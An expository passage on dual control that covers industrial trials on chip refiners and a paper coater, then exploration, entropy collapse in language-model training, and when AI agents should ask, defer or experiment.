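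Normally, narrowing the gap between the plates raises the load. If the gap becomes too small, the pad collapses and the load falls, so the gain has changed sign. A controller still using the old sign responds to the low load by closing the plates further, which lowers the load again, until the plates touch. The pad re-forms only at a wider gap than the one where it collapsed. The collapse point also moves with plate wear and the wood supply, so a fixed limit on the gap would have to be very conservative.

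Dumont and Åström (1988), in *Wood Chip Refiner Control*, proposed two cost functions designed for this behaviour, and the resulting controllers performed well in simulation. According to a later Canadian patent, *Automatic Refiner Load Control*, nobody had implemented the system on a refiner.

In *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load* (1994), Allison tested a different design on an industrial refiner in a mill. The estimator used several models at once to track both slow wear and sudden collapses. The controller was a certainty-equivalence design with constraints and an extra cost term that encouraged probing. Allison and colleagues published the work in *Dual Adaptive-Control of Chip Refiner Motor Load - Industrial Results* (1995).

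Ismail believes this was the first use of dual control in the process industries. But in a history of refiner control written seven years after Allison's thesis, Ismail does not mention the controller staying in service, and notes that many refiners still had no closed-loop control. Ismail's own refiner controller recovered from a simulated pad collapse, but was not guaranteed to prevent one. Economic conditions at the time made it very difficult to find a mill willing to test it.

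### A paper coater in Scotland

Ismail did find a mill for the coater. The machine spreads coating on a moving sheet of paper with a thin steel blade, and 35 actuators adjust the pressure across the blade's width. Pressing harder normally leaves more coating on the paper, but as the blade wears or operating conditions change, more pressure can start to leave less coating. The gain can have different signs at different points along the blade.

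The mill already had a Dahlin controller, a standard design with fixed settings. It switched itself off when the loop became unstable, and operators then ran the coater by hand. Blades lasted nine hours on average, and at the time of the trials automatic control was off for more than half of each blade's life.

Ismail and an engineer from Honeywell-Measurex spent two weeks testing the dual controller. They measured the spread in coat weight across the sheet as twice the standard deviation.

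| Trial | Gain | Compared with | Result with the dual controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversed | Manual control | Spread about 50 per cent lower |
| 2 | Normal, except at one edge | Dahlin controller | No significant improvement |
| 3 | Mostly normal | The same controller with weaker probing | Significant drop in spread |
| 5 | Reversed | Manual control | Spread more than 60 per cent lower |
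| 7 | Mostly reversed | Dahlin controller | Significantly lower spread |

In trial 2, the Dahlin controller's spread was about 0.26 grams per square metre, excluding an error at one edge. Ismail estimated the theoretical minimum at 0.19, so no controller could have improved on it much. In trial 4, the gains drifted from normal to reversed, and the dual controller performed much worse as they approached zero. Accurate estimates of the gains help little there because the actuators have hardly any effect.

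The large improvements were over manual control or a controller with fixed settings. No cautious or certainty-equivalence adaptive controller ran on the coater, so much of the benefit may have come simply from tracking the sign of the gain. The evidence for probing is mixed. After the researchers doubled the probing weight during trial 3, the estimates improved, especially at one edge of the sheet, and the dual controller could then correct the error there. When they raised the weight further during trial 4, they noticed no improvement.

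The mill crew asked to keep the controller after the trials. It ran for about two months, until a lack of technical support and tuning guidelines ended its use. In 2001 Ismail wrote that work to commercialize it was under way.

Filatov and Unbehauen also applied dual control to laboratory equipment, including a hydraulic positioning system. Such tests can show that a controller works with real sensors and actuators, but not whether a mill could keep it running. The industrial evidence also comes largely from one university, the University of British Columbia, where Allison and Ismail wrote their theses and Dumont supervised Ismail's.

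### Computing time

The computing needed for the exact optimum still grows too fast with the number of unknown parameters, but engineers can still use approximations. Ismail's coater controller used an explicit formula and ran on a Windows PC in 2001, with 12 seconds between scans. The one-step controller of Dong and colleagues takes only microseconds per decision.

Faster computers have removed the objection that computing is too slow for many approximate controllers. They also make it easier to compare probing weights in simulation. The coater controller was already fast enough when the mill stopped using it, so slow computing cannot be the reason.

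### Missing stability guarantees

The convergence theorem of Goodwin and colleagues requires the sign of the gain to be known, so it does not cover the refiner or the coater, two of the plants for which dual control seems most useful. The theorem also assumes a known time delay and an upper limit on the complexity of the plant.

But industry has tried adaptive controllers without such proofs. Åström dates the self-tuning trials on a paper machine and an ore crusher to 1973, and the theorem didn't appear until 1980. In many process plants an operator can take over when a controller performs badly, as the coater's operators regularly did.

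Aircraft leave much less room for error. In November 1967, an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, after its adaptive control system began to oscillate. Dumont notes in *EECE 574*, a university course on adaptive control, that gain scheduling eventually solved the flight-control problem. A gain schedule changes the controller's settings according to a measured operating condition, such as airspeed. The lack of guarantees is probably a serious obstacle in safety-critical systems, and faster computers do not remove it.

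### Operators and deliberate disturbances

The crew in the coater trials wanted to keep the controller even though it disturbed the product on purpose, so the trials do not support the expectation that operators would dislike such a controller. In trial 3, stronger probing led to a more uniform product. A crew that saw no benefit from the probing might well react differently.

Poor coordination caused trouble in trial 6, when the machine operator moved the whole blade beam by hand to correct the average coat weight. The researchers did not know this and could not explain why the controller's performance was getting worse. They switched to the Dahlin controller, but the spread grew further, and they switched back. A dual controller's probes can make such incidents harder to diagnose, so the operator's display should show when the controller is probing.

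### Tuning and technical support

The best-documented reason for stopping is the difficulty of tuning, which Ismail describes for the coater. The controller's cost function had four weights, for control effort, blade bending, operation with a reversed gain, and uncertainty, initially set to 0.0001, 0.000001, 0 and 5,000 respectively. An engineer could hardly guess these values, and they would probably not suit another coater. Ismail wrote that the controller would need fewer tuning parameters, written guidelines and an interface for non-experts before mills would accept it.

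The weight on reversed-gain operation was zero because the coater did not behave as the published model predicted. In the model, the right actuator positions would always restore the normal gain, but on the coater the gain was at times reversed across the whole blade, whatever the positions. Someone had to recognise this and change the design. Setting up the software had already taken nearly four months.

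The estimator waited 150 scans, or half an hour, before using its estimates of the noise variances. Sheet breaks and blade changes repeatedly interrupted the controller, and each restart brought another wait. Ismail developed an estimator that avoided the delay but tested it only in simulation.

Ordinary adaptive control has had similar problems. The Swedish company ASEA, later part of ABB, began selling a control system with a self-tuning regulator in the early 1980s. Its specialist group had grown to 30 people by 1984, but Åström reports that the product was difficult to hand over to the standard sales and commissioning staff. A dual controller is harder to hand over because someone must also choose how much it probes. Faster computers can help find a good weight for a given model, but people still need the expertise to notice when the model is wrong.

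### Plants that already provide enough information

Probing brings little benefit in some plants. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (Paulen and Fikar, 2019) simulates a membrane process that concentrates one dissolved substance and washes out another. The controller chooses how much water to add over time to finish the batch as quickly as possible. Three parameters of the membrane model are uncertain by up to 10 per cent.

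The batch took 9.25 hours when the true parameters were known. A controller that learned only passively took 9.27 hours, so even perfect knowledge would have saved just over a minute. The dual controller briefly added water near the start, which revealed how the second substance affects the flow through the membrane. Its batch time was practically equal to the optimum.

The passive controller did so well partly because its normal first action was to add no water, which is also the best way to estimate one of the parameters that determine when to change the input. Over 1,000 simulations with different parameters, both controllers stayed close to the optimum, and their results varied much less than those of a controller that did not learn. The passive controller only had to evaluate a formula, whereas the dual one needed minutes of computing. Paulen and Fikar concluded that a dual controller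 would not be essential for this plant, and suggested using their method at the design stage to find out whether a plant needs one.

Uncertainty of 10 per cent is very different from not knowing the sign of a gain, so the result is weak evidence about refiners. It does agree with the second coater trial and with Królikowski and Horla's simulations, where changes in the target already excited the plant.

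### Cheaper substitutes

In most factories, the main alternative to dual control is a short tuning test, and the most successful of these is relay auto-tuning. When an engineer presses a button, a relay replaces the controller and switches the input between two levels each time the output crosses its target. This makes the output oscillate, and the size and period of the oscillation determine the new controller settings. If the input switches between +d and −d and the output oscillates with amplitude A, the feedback gain that would just sustain an oscillation is about 4d/(πA). With d = 0.5 and A = 0.2, this gain is about 3.2, and the tuner sets the controller's gain safely below that.

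The relay auto-tuning test is a form of probing, but it lasts a limited time and the operator decides when to run it. In 2018 Åström put the number of controllers with relay auto-tuning at more than 100,000. The method requires knowing the sign of the gain, because with the wrong sign the relay pushes the output away from the target and no oscillation develops. The result of a single test also becomes outdated if the gain changes soon afterwards.

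Gain scheduling needs no test signal during operation, but it requires a measurement that predicts the gain. On a refiner it can compensate for gradual plate wear, though not for a collapse point that moves unpredictably. Dumont advises using the simplest technique that meets the specification, and adaptive control only when a fixed controller cannot combine adequate performance with robustness.

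Simpler controllers exist even for the refiner. Ismail describes one by Owen and colleagues that has fixed settings and an added test signal. When a statistical test indicates that the gain has probably reversed, the controller switches off and the plates move apart by a preset distance.

The system in *Automatic Refiner Load Control* lowers the set-point instead. In its preferred version, it estimates the gain every second and divides the estimate by its standard deviation. It adds up the past minute's values that have the wrong sign, and if the total passes a threshold, it reduces the set-point to about the highest load reached during that minute. This deals with a common cause of collapse, a set-point that the refiner could not reach even with a more accurate gain estimate. The pulp may then receive too little energy, so the system alerts the operator, who can apply more in another refiner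 or change the production rate.

Simple strategies can also bring large benefits. *Industrial Implementation of Motor Load and Freeness Control of Chemimechanical Pulp Refiners* (Tessier and Broderick, 1997) describes a strategy without dual control that reduced the variation in freeness, a measure of how easily pulp drains, by more than 70 per cent. Energy use per ton fell by 3.5 per cent, and paper production rose by 2.5 per cent because the paper broke less often. A dual controller would have to improve on results like these rather than on those of manual operation.

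### A checklist for a candidate plant

According to Ismail, Wittenmark considered dual control appropriate or even necessary in two situations. One is a short task that starts with poor estimates, such as controlling a patient's blood pressure after surgery, where the controller typically has fewer than 200 samples and patients respond very differently to the drug. The other is a plant whose parameters change rapidly and may change sign.

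For a continuously running plant, the case for dual control is strongest when most of the following are true:

- The gain can change sign, and acting on the wrong sign does serious damage.
- The logs show P larger than b̂² while the output is off target, so the present controller may have turned off.
- The set-point is steady, and normal corrections reveal little about the gain.
- No available measurement predicts the gain well enough for a gain schedule.
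- The gain changes too quickly for occasional tests, but slowly enough for the controller to use what it learns.
- The product can tolerate probes large enough to stand out from the noise.
- In simulations with several plausible rates of drift, the dual controller clearly outperforms both the same controller without probing and a simple controller with scheduled tests.
- Someone at the plant can retune the controller and recognise a faulty model after the designers have left. The Scottish mill had nobody in this role.

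## Caution and information seeking in reinforcement learning and AI agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves its choices by trial and error, using the rewards that follow its actions. Researchers in this field use the terms exploitation and exploration for what Feldbaum called directing and investigating. Many of their tasks restart, which gives agents an advantage that a plant's controller lacks. A program can lose its first thousand games of chess and use what it learned in the next thousand, whereas the controller of a ship or a chip refiner gets one continuous run.

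### Counterparts of the controllers

The usual ways of choosing actions resemble the controllers described so far, but none of the matches is exact.

| Agent's method | Nearest controller | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action that looks best under the estimated model | Certainty equivalence | A poor estimate need not lead to large, informative actions |
| Subtract a penalty for uncertainty | Cautious control | The designer chooses the penalty, and an action may have no weaker version |
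| Take a random action now and then | Added test signal | The random action may be the most harmful one available |
| Add a bonus for uncertain actions | Information reward in the one-step cost | An agent that plans ahead can head for a distant, unfamiliar state |

In the integrator, caution follows from the quadratic cost. An agent that maximises its average reward has no such reason to avoid uncertain actions, so the designer has to add caution. This added caution can be more extreme than cautious control. Suppose doing nothing earns 0, and an untried action has an estimated reward of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the designer subtracts one standard deviation from the estimate, the action scores −0.9 and the agent never tries it, whereas a cautious controller with a similar estimate would still apply a small input.

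Random actions do not depend on what the agent knows. An agent that has ten actions and chooses at random on one step in ten will randomly try each action about once every hundred steps, even if it has already tried that action thousands of times.

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, has no close counterpart among these controllers. The agent draws one model at random from its belief and acts as though that model were true. In the example above, the draw favours the untried action 54 per cent of the time. If later trials lower the estimate to −0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.05, that share falls to 2 per cent, so exploration fades as the agent learns.

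### Greedy rules that stop learning

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Suppose arm A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and arm B 50 per cent. A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher observed success rate. With probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, A fails its trial and B succeeds. Because B has succeeded once, its observed rate always stays above A's rate of zero, so the agent never tries A again and gets about 200 fewer successes per 1,000 trials than it would by always choosing A.

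*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when this can happen for any finite list of possible reward patterns. A greedy agent's average loss per trial shrinks to zero, whatever its starting data, exactly when knowing the true average reward of any inferior arm is enough to prove that arm inferior. For example, if the agent knows that the two success rates add to 1.2, learning that B's rate is 0.5 also reveals that A's is 0.7. Otherwise, some false pattern matches the truth about an inferior arm but makes that arm the best. The agent can then adopt the false pattern and never see anything that contradicts it.

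Slivkins and colleagues found that the greedy rule fails in almost all cases of several common bandit problems, including those with linear rewards. It can succeed when circumstances vary enough between choices, because the best arm then varies too. Tse saw the same kind of accidental learning in the soft-landing task.

The same failure occurs with continuous inputs. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies the plant y = θu + e, where the noise e has a standard deviation of 3 and the best input is θ − 1. The true θ is 2.5, so the best input is 1.5. A certainty-equivalence controller subtracts 1 from its latest estimate of θ and applies the result. If the estimate is 1, the input is zero, the output contains no information about θ, and the estimate never changes again.

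In 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate converged to 1 in about 20 per cent of cases. It can do so without ever equalling 1 exactly. For example, if the squared inputs so far add up to 10 and the estimate is 1.1, the next input is 0.1. An ordinary disturbance of 3 then changes the estimate by 0.03, while the difference between 1.1 and the true value raises it by only 0.0014. Each step multiplies the input by roughly 1.3 or 0.7, depending on the sign of the disturbance. One increase and one decrease together leave 91 per cent of the input, and over many steps the typical input halves about every 14 steps.

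This looks like turn-off, but the controller ignores P and so isn't cautious. It stops learning because the best input for one wrong value of θ happens to be uninformative. If the designer knows that θ is above 1.5 and restricts the estimate to that range, the estimate can't get stuck at 1 and converges to the true value. In the integrator, certainty equivalence has the opposite problem, because it produces enormous inputs.

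A time-varying parameter does not necessarily help. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, a fifth of the runs still ended at 1. Limiting the estimator's memory did help, because an estimate based on fewer data moves more at each step, and noise can then move it away from the trap.

Researchers took some time to recognise the problem. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated certainty-equivalence control with two unknown parameters and found that the control rule converged to the correct one. Keskin and Zeevi recount that in 1982 Lai and Robbins used a counterexample to disprove the conjecture that this holds in general. Occasional failures are easy to miss in a modest number of simulations.

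Rothschild showed in 1974 that it can be optimal for an agent that discounts future rewards to stop exploring and settle on an inferior arm, because the reward given up while searching for the better arm may exceed the gain from finding it.

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist that bids for search advertisements. Customers also arrive without advertising, so a florist that stops bidding keeps selling but never learns whether bidding would have paid. In one test, the florist initially assigns a probability of only 2 per cent to markets in which clicks respond well to bids. A planner that acts on point estimates never bids, and earns less than half the revenue of an informed seller.

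Posterior sampling escapes turn-off because it sometimes draws one of the unlikely markets and bids accordingly. Each draw has a 2 per cent chance of doing this, so with one draw per selling season the first bid comes after fifty seasons on average. Drawing again in every period of the season shortens the wait to about three seasons.

Averaged over several markets, the revenue lost in 500 seasons was $33.6 with a draw every period, $74.0 with point estimates and $109.4 with a draw every season. But in a strong market, point estimates lost less than drawing every period ($11 against $25), because the planner's ordinary bids already provided the information. Mohammadi gave the agent the correct form of the demand model, so a real product launch would probably be harder.

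Adding noise can also keep a greedy controller from settling on a wrong decision. In the simulations of *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017), an electricity company's greedy prices soon settled at a wrong value, and the loss grew in proportion to time. With random perturbations, the prices kept varying and the estimates converged to the true values.

### Entropy collapse in language models

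Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a language model's answers until further training has little variation to learn from. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities for the next token, and entropy measures how spread out they are. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent have an entropy of 0.06.

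In training on mathematics and programming, the model typically writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects entropy. Raising the probability of a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while raising that of an unlikely token increases it. Since a capable model's likely answers are often correct, entropy tends to fall.

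The fall can then sustain itself. If a good alternative has a probability of 1 per cent, a group of eight answers includes it about 8 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, this drops to 0.8 per cent. The trainer can't reward an answer that the model never writes. If all eight answers receive the same score, none scores above the average, and the update is zero. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that low entropy limits the size of later updates. This result is the closest parallel to turn-off.

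*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises experiments on eleven models from four families. In the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

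A collapsed language model writes much the same answer every time because training has rewarded that answer. This only partly resembles turn-off, because a large variance estimate P isn't the cause. The greedy bandit agent is a better comparison, since it also stops trying alternatives after early success.

Low entropy can also mean the model has found good answers, just as a small input can mean control is good. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test.

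The timing of entropy collapse seems to matter more than the final entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that models whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse, while a difference in entropy confined to the last steps had little effect.

Jin and colleagues also showed that a model can improve without losing entropy. They added a reward for entropy that strengthened when entropy fell below its starting level and weakened when entropy rose above that level. With this reward, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary training run, which had levelled off early.

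Trainers often limit how much each update can change a token's probability, to about 20 per cent in either direction. Another remedy is to raise only the upper limit, to 28 per cent, which lets unlikely but successful tokens gain probability faster. In the same study, this prevented the collapse. Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits, which biases the calculated change upwards, so updates reach the upper limit too soon and the lower limit too late. Calculating these values at full precision removes the bias.

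### Dual control as Bayesian reinforcement learning

Bayesian reinforcement learning treats the agent's belief as part of the state and, when planning, accounts for how future observations will change that belief. Klenske and Hennig pointed out in 2015 that this is the same problem as Feldbaum's, and that few machine learning researchers knew the approximations from the 1970s. They extended wide-sense control and compared the result with certainty equivalence and with an exploration bonus, a term in the cost that penalises the predicted variance of the parameters.

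Each controller ran 50 times on each of four simulated tasks. The first had two steps and one unknown gain. In the second, a cart had to stay still, then had five steps in which errors carried no penalty, and then had to move precisely. The third had two unknown parameters, only one of which affected the route the cart had to follow. In the fourth, controlling the cart depended on one parameter and then another, and the controller assumed that both were drifting.

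| Average cost | Two steps | Penalty-free period | One relevant parameter | Drifting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model known | 0.67 | 1.75 | 7.15 | 0.66 |
| Certainty equivalence | 0.84 | 2.49 | 15.72 | 1.76 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.99 | 2.64 | 20.88 | 84.91 |
| Wide-sense dual control | 0.77 | 1.96 | 14.33 | 1.62 |

The second task shows the benefit of planning most clearly. The certainty-equivalence controller learned little while the cart stood still, so it had a poor model when the movements began. The bonus made the cart explore from the start, when errors were heavily penalized. The dual controller waited for the penalty-free period and then explored vigorously.

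In the fourth task, the bonus made the cart keep going back to refresh estimates it no longer needed, which explains the cost of 84.91. A bonus for any reduction in uncertainty works poorly when parameters drift, because there is always more uncertainty to reduce.

The evidence that the dual controller beats certainty equivalence is weaker. Judging by the reported standard deviations, only the difference in the second task is clearly larger than chance. All the controllers faced the same random disturbances, so a paired comparison might be more sensitive. The bonus depends on a weight that Klenske and Hennig had to choose, and a smaller weight would probably have hurt performance less in the fourth task.

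### An exploration bonus for linear-quadratic control

*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, published in March 2026, uses a bonus that fits into standard control calculations. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best feedback law for a linear plant when the cost is quadratic in the state x and the input u. The method keeps a matrix V of the summed squares and products of past states and inputs, with a small constant added to the diagonal, and subtracts a multiple of V⁻¹ from the penalties on x and u.

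Suppose the penalties on x² and u² are both 1, the squared states so far add up to 100, the squared inputs add up to 4, and the products of state and input add up to zero. With a multiplier of 2, the penalty on x² falls to 0.98 and the penalty on u² falls to 0.5. The penalty on u² falls further because the data contain less information about the effect of the inputs. The controller therefore uses larger inputs, whereas a cautious controller would use smaller ones.

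The products matter when the plant has been running under a fixed feedback u = −k x, because the effects of x and u are then impossible to separate. The bonus is then roughly proportional to (u + k x)², so it rewards the controller for changing its old feedback. The controller adds no random noise, and it recalculates the feedback only after the determinant of V has doubled and a minimum time has passed.

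If the bonus is too large, the cost function has no minimum, as with the determinant ratio. The method has a fallback for that case, but never needed it in two simulated examples, the pitch of an aircraft and an uncrewed aerial vehicle.

Each example had 40 runs of 200 steps. The bonus had the lowest median loss in both examples, but the other methods, which included posterior sampling and certainty equivalence with added noise, had similar losses. Computing time differed more, and two other methods that favour uncertain actions took about ten times as long for each update.

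In theory, the extra control cost of not knowing the plant grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any method can guarantee. The proof requires an initial estimate good enough to give a stabilising controller, so it does not cover the running example, where even the sign of the gain is uncertain. The bonus also depends on constants that are unknown in practice, so the researchers tuned it for the simulations.

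### Active inference

Active inference makes seeking information part of the agent's basic objective. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. An action's expected free energy is lower when the agent expects to gain more information from it and when the expected observations more closely match those the agent prefers.

For the integrator, the expected information about the gain is ½ ln(1 + P u²), half the logarithm of the determinant ratio. In the running example, it is 0.005 for the cautious input of −0.099 and 0.35 for an input of −1. Suppose the agent's preferred outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². It then minimises

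(y + b̂u)² + P u² − s² ln(1 + P u²)

If b̂ = 0, the best input is zero for s² up to 1, and above that it satisfies P u² = s² − 1. With P = 1 and s² = 3, the agent applies ±1.41, almost the same as the optimal controller for a long task. With s² = 1, it would not probe. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give information, here by setting the preferred variance s².

In July 2026, Corva examined when the information term affects the agent's choice. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries had shown that it has no effect in a linear plant with known coefficients and fixed normal noise, because every action yields the same amount of information. Control theorists call this the absence of a dual effect.

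This changes when the sensor's noise depends on the state. With the noise variance of 1 + x² from the earlier example, keeping the expected state at 0 yields 0.55 units of information, while moving it to 2 yields 0.17. With a fixed noise variance of 1, both actions would yield 0.55. Corva proved a more general version of this result for agents that use the standard approximate filter.

The result concerns the amount of information, not its use. Wang and colleagues give an example of a penalty that no later input can change. An active-inference agent would still count learning about that penalty as a benefit, even though it could not use the information to reduce the penalty.

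### Whether agents explore enough

An agent built on a language model can search the web, write software or operate other programs. During a task, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, and the agent learns only from what it sees. Exploration in training is therefore a separate question from exploration within a task.

There is some evidence that preserving variety during training can produce a more capable agent. Petrenko and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. With the numerical corrections alone, the agents completed 79 per cent of the normal test tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones, the best results reported at the time. These results do not show whether the finished agent will try a second approach when its first one works poorly.

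An average score is a poor test of whether an agent gives up on an option too early. In the two-armed bandit, always choosing the better arm gives 14 successes in 20 trials. An agent stuck on the other arm gets about 10, but this happens in only 15 per cent of runs, so it lowers the average by just 0.6. An interactive test should also count the runs in which the agent drops an option after one bad result and never returns to it. Dropping an option near the end of a task may be reasonable, though, because the agent has no time left to use what it would learn from another trial.

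### Asking as a form of probing

An agent can also learn by asking a person. Like probing, asking sacrifices some immediate performance to improve later choices. But the answer can arrive before the agent acts, so asking, unlike physical probing, can be worthwhile even when only one step remains.

In the running example, suppose someone can tell the controller whether the gain is positive or negative. If it is positive, the best input for the next step is −0.77, and if it is negative, +0.83. Excluding noise, the expected squared output falls from 0.99 to 0.36. This one answer can also end the turn-off, because both inputs are about eight times the size of the cautious one and so reveal much more about the size of the gain.

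The controller should ask the person if the penalty for asking is less than 0.63, the amount by which a reliable answer reduces the loss. A higher penalty is acceptable if the answer will also help at later steps. An unreliable answer is worth much less. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time, the reduction drops to 0.22.

Waiting for an answer also worsens control. If the answer takes ten steps and the controller does nothing in the meantime, the expected squared outputs add up to 65, compared with 10 under perfect control. An agent that interrupts its user with every small doubt uses up attention that the user may need for a more important question.

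The agent needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty to decide when to ask. Reinforcement learning can make that measure less reliable. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities their model gave to both right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between them. Overconfidence was worse where entropy collapse was more severe. The model's entropy on a problem was also only weakly related to whether it would answer correctly. An agent following a rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80 per cent" would therefore ask too few questions, often about the wrong problems. Their experiments used a mathematics model, so a designer should measure an agent's calibration directly before relying on such a rule.

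### Holding back and experimenting

Some agents hand a decision to a person when they are unsure. This prevents many mistakes, but it can also preserve the uncertainty that made the agent defer. Suppose an unfamiliar action saves 1 unit of work when it succeeds and adds 14 units when it fails, and the agent's belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in ten uses. The expected result of the next use is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 14, or −0.5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead won't take the action. If it never sees the action used, its belief won't change and it will never take the action, even if the action is perfectly safe.

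An agent that defers can still learn by observing people. If it sees a person use the action six times without a failure, its estimated failure rate drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 16, and the expected result becomes slightly positive. The agent has to receive the outcome as well as the decision, so it learns nothing about difficult cases that a system passes to staff without reporting the results back.

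The agent could instead experiment, and stop for good after the first failure. The expected gain is positive if the action will be available at least 17 times, and is about 9 units if it will be available 100 times. But under the same belief, there is a 92 per cent chance that the agent will cause a failure within those 100 opportunities.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure and who suffers it. A failed test of a program in an isolated copy wastes some computing time, and the calculation above is a reasonable guide. Deleting a customer's only records is different because the agent may have no way to undo it and the customer did not agree to the experiment. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be unfair to the current user because later users get most of the benefit. A deployed agent often resembles Klenske and Hennig's single ongoing run more than a game that restarts,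 because nothing guarantees that it can return to a known state.

For such actions, wrongly holding back is usually the better mistake, because a person can correct it later. The agent can still reduce its uncertainty by asking, by watching people do the task or by practising on a copy. Safety checks like those in the gatekeeper method can rule out some dangerous experiments if the agent's model includes the danger. When an action is reversible and the agent will need it often, refusing to try it is harder to justify, and a few small, supervised trials will often take less effort than asking the same question every time.
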